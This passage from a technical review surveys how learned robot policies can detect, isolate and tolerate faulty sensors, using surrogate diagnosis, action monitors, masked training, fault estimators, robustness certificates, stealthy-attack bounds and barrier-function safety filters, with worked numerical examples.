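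The surrogate's advantage is that the contributions simply add up, so the software can trace an abnormal correction back to the inputs that caused it. Ziegler and colleagues divided the stride into 20 parts and recorded the healthy averages for each part. The software flags a joint when its correction is more than two standard deviations from the healthy average for that part. It then scores each sensor U by

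S_U = Σ [c_ij(t) − c̄_ij] · sign[Δ_j(t) − Δ̄_j],

where bars mark healthy averages at the same phase, and the sum covers every flagged joint and time and every input that belongs to the sensor. The sensor with the highest score is the suspect.

Suppose a joint's correction is normally 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and has risen to 0.08. With a baseline of zero, the contributions are as follows.

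| Source | Healthy contribution | Present contribution | Added to the sensor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh position sensor | 0.01 | 0.06 | +0.05 |
| Gyroscope | 0 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| Foot contact sensor | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Total correction | 0.02 | 0.08 | |

The thigh sensor contributes most of the abnormal change, so it gains the most. The contact sensor loses a little because its change opposes the abnormal correction. In the real test, one thigh sensor had an offset, and that sensor accounted for 49 percent of the abnormal correction.

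### How often it found the right sensor

Ziegler and colleagues injected 37 faults, including offsets, drifts, stuck readings, dropouts, spikes and false foot contacts. The software had to identify the faulty one among 34 sensors or groups of inputs, using 16 recorded runs for each fault. They then tested repairs on 20 of the fault types, running 32 new episodes of each, half of them with a sideways push. If the suspect reading normally varies a lot over a stride, the software replaces it with its healthy average for the current phase. Otherwise it estimates a bias and subtracts it, except for contact signals, which it sets to a constant value. An episode counts as walking if the robot stays up for 20 seconds and keeps close to the commanded velocity.

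| Method | Faults correctly identified, of 37 | Episodes with walking, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 |
| Surrogate, diagnosis from earlier runs | 27 | 429 |
| Surrogate, diagnosis during the run | – | 382 |
| Gradients of the policy | 33 | 408 |
| Boosted-tree surrogate | 5 | 277 |
| Deviation from the healthy reading | 8 | 248 |
| Correct sensor given | 37 | 451 |

The gradient method measures how strongly the policy's output depends on each reading, so it needs access to the policy's internals. It identified 33 faults and the surrogate identified 27, a difference that could be due to chance. Repairs based on the surrogate nevertheless led to more walking. The identification and repair results are not directly comparable, because the repair test left out 17 of the faults.

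The poor result for simple deviation is easier to explain. This method picks the sensor whose reading differs most from its healthy value at the same phase. When a bad sensor makes a robot stumble, the healthy sensors correctly measure the unusual motion, so their readings can deviate more than the faulty one's. The humidity chamber described earlier had the same problem.

The most surprising result came from boosted trees, which are sets of decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of those before it. They predicted the policy's healthy actions about as well as the other surrogate did, with an R² of 0.9764 against 0.9766, yet they identified only 5 faults. Repairs based on them were not clearly better than no repair. Part of the reason may be that trees give constant outputs beyond the edge of their training data, where faulty readings often lie. Ziegler and colleagues caution that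 the two surrogates also flagged different moments as abnormal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method of tracing contributions. It does show that predicting healthy actions accurately is not enough for diagnosis.

The choice of faults inflates the headline result. Ziegler and colleagues selected ten of the faults during development because of how their method performed on them. For the nine of these in the repair test, walking rose from 32 to 76 percent of episodes. For the other eleven fault types, it rose only from 47 to 60 percent, which is probably a better guide to performance on new faults.

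The surrogate also worked on two other simulated robots, the Go1 and the larger ANYmal C, when fitted separately to each. It identified 6 of 13 faults on the Go1 and 8 of 13 on the ANYmal C. With it, the Go1 walked in 305 of 352 episodes, up from 197, and the ANYmal C walked in 265, up from 162. The gradient method did better on both robots, with 319 episodes on the Go1 and 283 on the ANYmal C. Even boosted trees helped, with 266 and 239. The ranking of methods on the Go2 may therefore not hold for other robots.

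### Diagnosis while the robot walks

The offline diagnosis assumes a fault is present and only identifies which sensor has it. To detect a fault during a run, the software calculates the share of flagged joints in successive one-second windows. It skips the first half-second and waits for five windows. After that, it raises an alarm when the lower quartile of the shares from all windows so far exceeds a threshold, so a brief disturbance has little effect.

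This rule makes 5.48 seconds the shortest possible detection delay. The faults were present from the start, and 444 of the 454 alarms came at exactly 5.48 seconds, so many of the faults were probably detectable earlier. The monitor cannot help a robot that falls within the first five seconds. A fault that begins later in a run could take much longer to detect, because the earlier healthy windows stay in the calculation, but Ziegler and colleagues did not test this.

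The monitor raised no alarms in 64 fault-free episodes. In 29 of these, noise or a push kept the robot from walking properly, so the monitor was not simply detecting bad walking. This is encouraging, but 64 episodes amount to at most 21 minutes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends up to 5.7 percent of episodes, or about one false alarm every six minutes. The software also received an input that a real robot would not have, which indicated whether the current run used noisy readings.

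The pushes lasted only 0.2 seconds, but a long slope or a heavy load could keep the corrections abnormal for the whole run. The monitor might then flag the sensor that correctly measured the tilt as faulty. An observer with a good plant model could include the slope as a disturbance, but the surrogate can't because it contains no physics.

The gait clock is another weak point. It restarts each time the front-left contact sensor registers a footfall, so a fault in that sensor can disturb every phase-based comparison. In tests of three such faults, the robot walked in 76 of 96 episodes without repair and in 71 with it. The method also depends on a repeating gait. A robot arm that handles different objects has no phase at which to compare readings, so the method would need another kind of reference. Ziegler and colleagues have not tested it on arms or on real robots.

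A surrogate can find only faults that change the policy's actions. It would miss a bias in a joint sensor that a VLA doesn't use, even if the arm's inner controller relies on that sensor. A physical residual could still detect the bias.

### Watching actions and progress

Some monitors look for signs that the policy is failing instead of checking the sensors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which combines two such checks. One compares successive plans. Many robot policies output a sequence of future actions, execute the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. A policy that works well usually plans similar actions for the overlapping period, while a failing one may alternate between different plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right.

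A single pair of plans can differ by chance, because these policies choose actions partly at random. Sentinel therefore draws many plans at each step and measures the statistical distance between the two sets. It adds up these distances during the run:

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_t,

where each D is the distance between one set of plans and the next. The alarm threshold is the level that 95 percent of successful calibration runs stay below. For new runs under the same conditions, this keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5 percent per run.

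This check misses policies that fail consistently, such as one that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. In simulated tests made up mainly of such cases, it detected only 44 percent of failures. Sentinel's other check sends a video of the run and a description of the task to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. Using both checks raised detection to 93 percent and the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The video check is slow, averaging 14 seconds per response for one model, but a stalled robot usually needs less urgent attention than an erratic one.

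Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushes a chair under a table. Sentinel detected all ten failed runs and raised one false alarm in ten successful ones. The failures came from unfamiliar object positions, not from faulty sensors. Sentinel's alarm would not have shown which of these was the cause.

A sensor fault can also leave the plans consistent. If a camera freezes, for example, the policy may keep making the same plan, and η would probably grow little. The video check might detect the lack of progress, but if its video comes from the frozen camera, it would report a stalled robot even while the arm was moving.

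Later monitors need less computation or use other signs of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) compares overlapping plans using only one plan per step, and smooths the result heavily so that occasional replanning does not trigger an alarm. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) estimates progress from the internal values of π0.5, which avoids a separate vision-language model but requires access to the policy. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) updates its monitor after deployment. In one selected example, a robot's fingers had worn in a way the camera could not show. The original monitor never raised an alarm because its score peaked at 0.71, below the threshold of 0.73. The updated monitor raised one after 3.5 seconds.

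An action monitor could still serve as the first stage of a diagnosis. An alarm from Sentinel could trigger a test using physical residuals or a surrogate, much as a disagreement between duplicate sensors triggered further tests on the F-8. This would work only if the robot can hold a safe position while the software collects enough evidence.

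## What should a policy do once a sensor is judged faulty?

Identifying a faulty sensor is useful only if the controller can then work without it. In a modular controller, which has a Kalman filter between its sensors and its decisions, the software only has to delete the sensor's row from the measurement matrix C and its row and column from the noise covariance R. The filter then computes a new gain from the reduced matrices, and the controller still receives position and speed estimates in the usual format.

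How much accuracy the filter loses without a sensor depends on the remaining sensors. The robot on a line can manage without its speed sensor, but without its position sensor the filter can only add up speed readings, so its position error grows over time.

The software can also keep the sensor but raise its assumed noise. Suppose the predicted position and the position reading each have a standard deviation of 1 cm, so the filter moves its estimate halfway towards each reading. Raising the sensor's assumed noise to 10 cm reduces that movement to about 1 percent of the way. A half-metre bias then shifts the estimate by 5 mm at the first sample instead of 25 cm. But the bias is in every reading, so the error grows to about 32 cm after ten seconds. Raising the noise only delays the harm from a bias unless another position sensor pulls the estimate back, so it is better suited to a sensor that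 has become noisier, or to a short wait for a firmer diagnosis.

An end-to-end policy has no separate step that can leave out a faulty reading, so something must replace the missing input. A policy with memory has also already processed the bad readings that arrived before the alarm. Engineers can increase a Kalman filter's error covariance P to make it rely less on its past estimates, but a network's memory has no equivalent setting.

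### Replacing or correcting the reading

A virtual sensor replaces the faulty sensor's reading with a value computed from other sensors, so the policy needs no change. *MDRC* (2026) does this for learned traffic-light controllers. With one or two of four sensors missing, it improved travel times by an average of 12.75 percent over an earlier defence.

Results on robots are less encouraging. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*, Peri, Pandit and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict a failed sensor's reading from the previous ten states. On a simulated two-legged walker, using these predictions worked better on average than filling in zeros. On Cassie, a more complex two-legged robot, performance in simulation still fell sharply. The researchers suspect that small prediction errors push the robot into unfamiliar states, where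 the predictions get worse.

Replacing a faulty camera's input with even a constant can help. Suh and colleagues replaced the network's internal encoding of the faulty image with the average encoding of healthy training images. When the scene camera's image was black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7 to 64.7 percent. But the share of runs in which the robot moved another object by more than 2 cm also rose, from 6.7 to 13.3 percent, possibly because the policy moves less when it receives a black image but treats the average encoding as a real view and acts on it.

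If the diagnosis is wrong, a virtual sensor can hide the fault. Suppose the robot's position sensor drifts at 0.3 m/s, but the software misidentifies the speed sensor as the faulty one. It replaces the speed reading with a speed calculated from successive positions, so the new speed includes the drift. The residual r₁ then falls to zero because both values used to compute it come from the faulty position sensor.

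A faulty sensor can stay in use if the software subtracts an estimate of its bias, which a filter with an added bias state can provide. This suits biases and slow drifts, but it doesn't fix a sensor that is stuck at one value. A wrong diagnosis adds a second error to the first. For example, a speed bias of 0.3 m/s looks like a position drift of −0.3 m/s. If the software corrects the position sensor for this drift, a position reading that was correct will be wrong by 3 metres after ten seconds, and the speed reading will still be biased.

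### Policies trained to do without a sensor

Engineers can instead train the policy to accept missing inputs. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early version called Sensor Dropout, which randomly removes whole sensors from the input during training.

Peri and colleagues added a flag for each low-dimensional sensor, such as a joint encoder, which measures a joint's angle. The flag is 1 if the sensor is available and 0 if it is not, so the policy can distinguish a missing reading from a true zero. If a camera is unavailable, the software leaves its image out of the set that a transformer combines. Training drops a random subset of sensors but always keeps at least one.

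The method was tested on a real Cassie robot with up to four leg encoders masked. The robot had to walk 2.43 metres at a commanded 0.25 m/s, which should take 9.72 seconds. For the standard policy, the software replaced the masked readings with zeros.

| Missing encoders | Standard policy | Policy trained with masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.96 s | 10.07 s |
| Left shin | Fell | 9.25 s |
| Right shin | Fell | 9.21 s |
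| Left tarsus (below the shin) | 12 s | 7.75 s |
| Right tarsus | 13 s | 8.11 s |
| Both shins | Fell | 8.73 s |
| All four | Fell | 7.65 s |

Each time is an average of only two trials, but the difference between walking and falling is clear. With healthy sensors, the masked policy was also closer to the commanded speed. Its main drawback was slower training. With one learning algorithm, training took 72 percent longer on average, or 27 percent longer if the simulated walker tasks are excluded.

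Peri and colleagues never masked sensors on the motor-driven joints, which the inner controller needs. They also assumed the robot already knows which sensor has failed, so their method replaces accommodation but not detection or isolation.

Later work has extended the idea to more sensors and longer histories. In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) trained eight kinds of policy on four simulated robots, again with flags. Each sensor was available about 61 percent of the time. A transformer that used recent readings did best on all four robots, although every policy did worse than with full information. The faults were all dropouts, although the paper also refers to drift. A failed group of sensors had a 90 percent chance of recovering at each step, so outages lasted only about 1.1 steps on average. A reading from one or two steps earlier is usually a good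 substitute during such a short outage, so these results are little evidence of how the policies would handle a sensor that stays broken.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove a limit on the average loss of future reward:

average loss ≤ [L_Q L_π / (1 − γ)] Σᵢ (1 − πᵢ) hᵢ.

Here πᵢ is the share of time sensor i works, and hᵢ is the average size of its reading. L_π measures how sharply the policy's actions respond to its inputs, L_Q measures how sharply future reward responds to those actions, and γ is the weight given to later rewards. The less sharply a policy reacts to any one reading, the lower the limit on its loss.

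Losing a camera in flight is closer to a lasting fault. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) reports success rates of 74, 85 and 92 percent after such a loss on aircraft with two, three and four cameras. In a real flight, the aircraft stopped moving forward, turned about 180 degrees to point a working camera at the target, and continued.

Masked training makes false alarms much less harmful. If the software masks a healthy encoder on Cassie, the robot keeps walking, so engineers can set a lower alarm threshold. Missed faults and wrong isolation remain dangerous. In both cases the policy receives a bad reading flagged as good, a combination that its training did not include.

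Suh and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor could raise a policy's success rate by recognising a frozen camera image and replacing it with a black one, if the policy had been trained with black images. They trained π0.5 with a black image from one camera in 20 percent of the samples. The trained policy succeeded in 94.7 percent of runs with the scene camera black, but in 53 percent with it frozen. Before this training, it had succeeded in 2.7 percent of runs with the scene camera frozen. For a frozen wrist camera, the training raised success only from zero to 30 percent.

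### Giving the policy a fault estimate

A mask only marks a reading as unavailable. A policy can also receive an estimate of what is wrong and learn a different response to each fault. The best evidence for this approach comes from motor faults, not sensor faults.

Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, trained a robot dog with an arm on its back to keep working when a leg motor weakened. A small network uses the last five observations to estimate the probability of a fault in each of the 12 leg joints. The walking policy receives these probabilities, and another network uses them to limit how far the body leans towards the faulty leg when the arm reaches for something. In an example run, the estimator identified each new fault within about 0.05 seconds.

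| Version | Survival, motor at 10% strength | Survival, motor dead |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.8% | 80.8% |
| Without the posture limit | 90.2% | 70.3% |
| Without the fault estimator | 67.7% | 52.5% |

The walking policy already receives the last 30 observations, so the estimator gives it no new measurements. The estimator infers the fault from data that the policy otherwise used poorly.

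A wrong fault estimate could be worse than none. If the software identified the front-left leg as faulty when the fault was in the front-right one, the robot might shift its weight onto the leg that cannot hold it. Using probabilities reduces this risk somewhat, because an uncertain estimator can spread the probability of a fault over several joints. The same risk would apply to a sensor version, in which the policy would learn to give less weight to one reading and rely on the others.

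### Switching to a simpler controller

The last option is to stop using the policy. A legged robot then needs a fallback controller that can at least bring it to a stable stance, because switching off the motors can make it fall. When Peri and colleagues cut Cassie's power during a squat, the robot fell over at once.

Simpler controllers can cope better with missing readings. In a simulated car race, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared a neural policy with a short program that had learned the same task. The researchers blocked the engine-speed and track-position sensors half the time. On one track, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the neural policy drove 21 metres. The program depended heavily on both sensors, so it did not do better by ignoring them. But each controller drove from the start, and switching controllers at speed may be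 harder.

A false alarm reduces performance because a slower or less capable controller takes over unnecessarily. The consequences of isolating the wrong sensor depend on which sensors the fallback uses. For example, a controller that uses only joint readings is a good fallback after a camera fault, but a bad one if a joint sensor is actually at fault. If the fallback uses none of the suspect sensors, the software only has to detect that there is a fault, without identifying which sensor caused it.

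### Is diagnosis needed at all?

Control engineers call a system active if it diagnoses a fault and then changes the controller, and passive if one controller tolerates faults without a diagnosis. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) call the active approach brittle because each kind of fault needs its own signature, and combinations of faults soon outnumber the prepared responses. They propose training one policy across many faults.

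There are three main objections to training a policy on simulated faults. The training covers only the faults that engineers thought to simulate, it may make the policy perform worse when nothing is wrong, and it leaves operators unaware that something needs repair. Most of the recent evidence on both sides concerns actuators rather than sensors.

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez simulated a floating platform with eight thrusters, any of which could be weak, dead or stuck open. They trained the policy with reinforcement learning, in which a second network, the critic, predicts future reward during training and is not used afterwards. Their critic received the true faults, but the policy did not. The table gives success rates with four faulty thrusters.

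| Policy | Critic received the true faults? | Fault information during operation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | None | 4.8% |
| Best policy with memory | No | None | 4.0% |
| No memory | Yes | None | 66.4% |
| With memory (the proposed design) | Yes | None | 70.2% |
| With a readable fault estimate | Yes | Its own estimate | About 59% |
| Ideal diagnosis | – | The true faults | 82.4% |

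The proposed policy does well without a diagnosis, and it succeeded every time with at most one fault. The improvement came from giving the critic information about the faults, which requires a simulator that can label them. Simulating faults was not enough, as the policies in the second row trained on the same faults and still failed almost completely. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the standard policy's training included faults.)

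Perfect diagnosis would still have added 12 percentage points, and 28 if all four thrusters were dead, but the policy's own readable estimate appears to lower performance by 11 points. About half of that drop comes from a change of design, since a version with the same layout but no training to estimate faults reached 64.4 percent. The rest of the drop suggests that an inaccurate diagnosis can be worse than none.

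In contrast, *FT-WBC* found that removing its estimator lowered survival by 24 to 28 points. A plausible explanation is that the platform can correct many thruster faults through ordinary feedback, by measuring how far it has drifted off target and pushing back. But a robot dog with a dead leg motor must change its posture before it falls, and the right posture depends on which leg is affected.

A policy trained with some faults may not handle others, though training can carry over to related faults. In *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to rotate a cube despite six kinds of command fault, but they note that their results do not establish robustness to faults more severe than those tested. Zhong and colleagues trained only on weakened motors, then locked a joint on the real robot.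 The robot stayed upright in 19 of 20 trials when placing an object at 50 cm. At 90 cm, it stayed upright in 14 of 20 trials and completed the task in only 9. A learned fault estimator also depends on the faults in its training.

Deng and colleagues' results give little support to the claim that fault training harms normal performance. Their policy succeeded in 99.1 percent of simulated runs without faults and 91.3 percent with faults, compared with 97.5 and 87.7 percent for the original policy. The new policy adds corrections to the original one and had extra training, which may explain some of the gain.

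The strongest objection to a policy that silently compensates for a fault is that it can hide the fault from operators. The policy can keep working until a second fault makes the task impossible, and a technician cannot tell from its actions which part to replace.

These results may not carry over to sensors. With a weak thruster, the policy still receives correct readings and can detect that the robot is off course. With a biased position sensor, the readings indicate that the robot is on target when it is not, and training cannot supply the missing information.

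Training can help with faults that leave visible gaps in the readings. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) found that learned traffic-light controllers were very unreliable with failed sensors unless their training had included such failures. But the masked policies of Peri and Vogt-Lowell both receive flags, so they depend on an external diagnosis. For sensors, the sensible design is probably a policy trained to tolerate missing readings, with a monitor that selects which readings to remove. False alarms then do little harm, and the operator can see from the monitor what to repair.

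### Does it help to detect corruption before repairing it?

Zhang and colleagues tested this for camera images in LIBERO-MAX. They ran X-VLA on 300 cases with three treatments: no restoration, restoration of every image, and restoration only when a quality check found a problem. They ran each case twice under each treatment, once with new image corruption partway through and once without, for a total of 1,800 runs.

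The check estimated the noise in each image and looked for solid black patches. The restoration filled in the patches from their surroundings and smoothed the noise. Neither step required retraining.

| Treatment | Success without new corruption | Success with new corruption |
|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 66.7% | 40.7% |
| Every image restored | 68.3% | 47.3% |
| Restoration after a quality check | 67.0% | 47.7% |

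Restoration helped, but using the check to decide when to restore was only 0.3 percentage points better than restoring constantly, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −3.3 to 4.0. The check triggered restoration for every new observation after the corruption began and for only 1.4 percent of observations in uncorrupted runs, so poor detection does not explain the small gain.

The check made little difference because restoring a healthy image did no measurable harm. It did cut the average computing time in the uncorrupted runs from 14.6 to 9.1 milliseconds per observation. Detection should matter more for repairs that damage healthy inputs, such as removing a camera or subtracting a bias.

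The tests also covered only image noise and black patches, in simulation and with one policy. The check would probably have missed a frozen camera, because the software examined each image separately and a repeated frame can be clean.

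## Can safety be guaranteed over a whole run?

Success rates measure how often a policy copes with a faulty sensor, but they cannot rule out a crash on the next run. Ruling one out would require a proof that the robot stays in safe states for as long as the fault lasts. Many existing proofs for neural policies cover only a single step and hold only while the error in the readings stays below a known limit.

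### What a per-step certificate covers

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes such a certificate for policies that choose from a finite list of actions. The network estimates the future reward of each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Software calculates how far these estimates could move if the readings were wrong by up to a radius ε. If the chosen action still has the highest estimate in the worst case, no error within that radius can change the choice. For a continuous action, such as an acceleration, a certificate can only bound how much the action changes.

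*CROP* (2021) obtains the radius by smoothing. The software adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the observation and averages the network's estimates. With the two highest averages scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and written q₁ and q₂, the radius is

ε = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 10 cm and the two values are 0.9 and 0.6, the radius is about 5 cm.

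A half-metre position bias is ten times the radius this certificate covers, and a drift that starts inside the radius eventually exceeds it. A smaller fault that stays inside the radius can still do harm by pushing a continuous action slightly in the same direction at every step.

When a policy chooses from a finite list of actions, per-step certificates can cover a whole run. If the fault changes no action, the robot moves exactly as it would with healthy sensors. But at any step without a certificate, the software must follow every action that the fault could cause. With m possible actions at each of n such steps, there are mⁿ runs to check (the 2020 paper prints nᵐ, apparently by mistake). Three possible actions at each of 20 steps give about 3.5 billion runs.

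Some certificates cover the whole run directly. *CROP* also defines a lower bound on total reward when the error stays within ε at every step. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) seeks a similar bound for runs of a fixed length. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds an exponential utility of the total reward, which can give very bad runs more weight than a plain average does.

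*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) instead sets a minimum acceptable expected reward and finds how much the sensors' behaviour can change before a policy falls below it. The worst-case expected reward only falls as the allowed change grows, so the software can find the limit by binary search.

A whole-run certificate allows for a constant bias inside the radius. However, a high expected reward does not rule out an occasional crash. The certificates also assume a limit on the error, and a broken sensor's error has no such limit.

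### A limit from a silent detector

A fault detector could supply the missing limit. Suppose a constant sensor error f eventually shifts a residual by g·f, where g is the steady-state gain, and the detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds J in either direction. If the residual has settled and there is still no alarm, the error can be at most

|f| ≤ J/|g|.

For the robot on a line with observer gains of 0.2, a speed bias of 0.3 m/s gives a position residual of 0.15 m, so the steady-state gain g has magnitude 0.5. With a threshold of 0.25 m, a speed bias that raises no alarm can be at most 0.5 m/s. If the policy's certificate covers errors up to ε, the designer needs a threshold of at most |g|ε. A position bias has a steady-state gain of zero, so no threshold limits its size.

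Noise and model errors can raise the limit by cancelling part of the fault's effect on the residual. If they can shift the residual by up to ν, the limit becomes (J + ν)/|g|. A fault above this limit can still act on the policy during the detection delay, so the proof has to cover that period separately.

Aviation uses a probabilistic version of this limit, called a protection level. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, derive one for a landing system in which a neural network finds points such as the runway's corners in a camera image. Software then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from these points. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves two redundant measurements for a residual. The protection level is the smallest ℓ for which

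Σ P(S) · P(error > ℓ and no alarm | S) ≤ allowed risk,

where the sum runs over a list of possible faults S, including no fault. If ℓ exceeds the largest error that is safe for the landing, the system is marked unavailable and the aircraft must rely on other instruments.

Bruvik and colleagues show that without the list of faults, the protection level is infinite, because some combinations of pixel errors match a different aircraft position exactly and leave the residual unchanged. Their calculation treats one image at a time, so it does not show how errors build up during an approach.

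### How small errors add up

Suppose a policy controls the robot's speed by commanding 0.2 m/s² of acceleration for every 1 m/s between the target and the reading. With a healthy sensor, each step shrinks any deviation from the target to 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 of its previous size. A speed bias of 0.5 m/s, the largest that can stay hidden in the example above, changes the command by 0.1 m/s². This adds only 0.01 m/s to the deviation Δ at each step:

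Δ(k+1) = 0.98 Δ(k) + 0.01.

| Steps since onset | Time | Deviation in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.01 m/s |
| 10 | 1 s | 0.09 m/s |
| 50 | 5 s | 0.32 m/s |
| 100 | 10 s | 0.43 m/s |
| 200 | 20 s | 0.49 m/s |
| Limit | – | 0.01/(1 − 0.98) = 0.50 m/s |

The total reaches 50 times the error added in one step. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s would produce a deviation with a standard deviation of only 0.05 m/s.

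This illustrative calculation assumes no noise, a linear plant and policy, and a closed loop that shrinks every deviation by at least 2 percent per step. The last assumption matters most. If each step multiplied deviations by 0.999, the limit would be 10 m/s, and if deviations didn't shrink at all, there would be no limit. A neural policy may shrink deviations in some states and enlarge them in others.

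Even in this example, the assumption holds only for speed. The policy does not correct the robot's position, so after a minute the robot is 27.5 metres from where it should be. Proving that it will not hit a wall requires a position reading with a known error limit and a policy that also corrects position.

### What can happen while the detector is silent

A real fault need not be constant. Security researchers therefore calculate every estimation error that could arise without an alarm, whatever the fault's shape. Leaving out noise, the observer's error obeys

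e(k+1) = A e(k) − L r(k),

which follows from substituting f = r − Ce into the earlier error equation. A silent detector limits r, but the stabilising term LC has disappeared. The error is therefore certain to stay bounded only if the plant settles by itself.

If the position sensor of the robot on a line drifts at 0.5 m/s, the position residual settles at 0.25 metres, exactly at the threshold, while the error in the estimate grows by 30 metres a minute. The limit J/|g| applies to a constant speed bias and does not protect against this drift.

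For plants that do settle, the earlier paper by Murguia and Ruths compares how much error two detectors can miss. A single-sample chi-squared test with threshold α allows a hidden error proportional to √α. In the long run, CUSUM allows a hidden error proportional to √c, where c is the offset it subtracts at every sample. With two sensors and false alarms on 1 percent of samples, α is 9.2 and c can be close to 2, so CUSUM roughly halves the bound on hidden error. In their simulated chemical reactor, a larger offset reduced the advantage to a factor of 1.28.

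*On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) studies attacks that keep the detector's alarm rate exactly at its healthy level, because a detector that suddenly stopped giving false alarms would look suspicious. It assumes the attacker controls every sensor and knows the plant, the observer and the detector. Since Gaussian noise has no upper limit, the paper calculates an ellipsoid that contains the possible errors when the noise and attack stay within limits of a chosen probability.

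In a simulated system with two state quantities and one sensor, Murguia and Ruths made this ellipsoid smaller by cutting the observer gains from 1.16 and −0.69 to 0.127 and −0.016, while keeping the same limit on how strongly noise affects the residual. Setting the gains to zero would remove the attacker's influence, but the observer would no longer use its sensor measurements. They also point out that an attacker can evade a check that only counts alarms by triggering the usual number. The attacker can then make the error in the samples that trigger alarms as large as desired, unless further checks limit the residual's average and spread.

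Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, calculate a worst-case limit for a stable plant whose disturbances and noise are bounded. In their example, the estimation error is at most 1.22 with healthy sensors. With a detector threshold of 1.72, just high enough to avoid all false alarms, an attack without an alarm could raise the error to 19.37:

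9.97 × 0.5 + 8.36 × 1.72 ≈ 19.4.

The first term comes from disturbances of up to 0.5 and the second from the attacked readings. The first alone is about four times the healthy limit, because the estimate no longer benefits from correct readings. So in this example, no threshold could reduce the limit during an attack to the healthy limit.

Lowering the threshold still helps, because the second term shrinks in proportion to it. In simulations of 1,000 random systems, Stafström and colleagues found that they could often cut the threshold by a quarter without causing many more false alarms.

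*Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) adds a check on the commands. The check calculates which commands are possible while the plant is safe and the detector raises no alarm, so a command outside that set is a warning. The calculated set is larger than the true one, so a command inside it does not prove that the plant is safe.

These calculations mostly assume linear plants and observers. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) allows a nonlinear plant with a neural controller. Its observer calculates lower and upper bounds on the state and the network's output, which it uses to monitor safety and detect sensor or actuator faults. The method was tested on simulated adaptive cruise control. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural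 Dynamics* (2026) trains neural models and controllers so that such bounds stay tight over a whole trajectory. Its tests include disturbances in the dynamics and commands, and its hardware results are only qualitative.

### Barrier functions and faulty sensors

Engineers can also change unsafe commands before they reach the motors. A barrier function h(x) is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A safety filter changes the proposed command as little as possible so that

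h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x(k)),

where γ lies between 0 and 1. If h starts at or above zero and the filter can always meet this condition, h never becomes negative. The proposed command can come from a neural policy, because the proof does not depend on how the policy chose it.

For a robot approaching a wall at 10 metres, the designer can use h = 10 − p − 2v, where the speed term makes the robot start braking early. With γ = 0.2, the condition becomes u ≤ 10 − p − 2.5v. At 8 metres and 1 m/s, the robot must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. But if the position sensor reads half a metre low, the filter allows the robot to reach 10.5 metres. Keeping the calculated h above 0.5 instead of zero would prevent this, provided the designer knows the error cannot exceed half a metre.

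Stafström and colleagues show that a safety filter can fail when the assumed error limit is too small. A filter built for the healthy error of 1.22 kept the plant safe until their attack moved the estimate further into the safe region. The filter then stopped intervening, and the plant settled in an unsafe state without an alarm. With a margin for an error of 19.37, the plant stayed safe under the same attack, but a margin almost 16 times as large can reduce performance considerably.

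*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that safety can be guaranteed using an estimate with bounded error when the motors have limited power. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) uses a learned safety filter on a Unitree Go2 robot dog whose position estimate drifts enough that the robot hits an obstacle with a standard filter. It reports that methods based on a single estimate tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Methods that cover a set of possible states can become too cautious when it is unclear which side of an obstacle to pass on.

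### Staying safe without knowing which sensor is faulty

If the designer can list which sensors might fail together, the filter does not need a limit on the size of their errors. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) uses a bank of extended Kalman filters, each leaving out the sensors in one listed fault pattern. The controller then looks for a command that satisfies the barrier condition for every estimate. Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s has two position sensors, which read 8 and 8.5 metres. One reading requires braking at 0.5 m/s² and the other at 1 m/s², so the robot brakes at 1 m/s². This command is safe whichever sensor is wrong, so the robot is protected during the detection delay.

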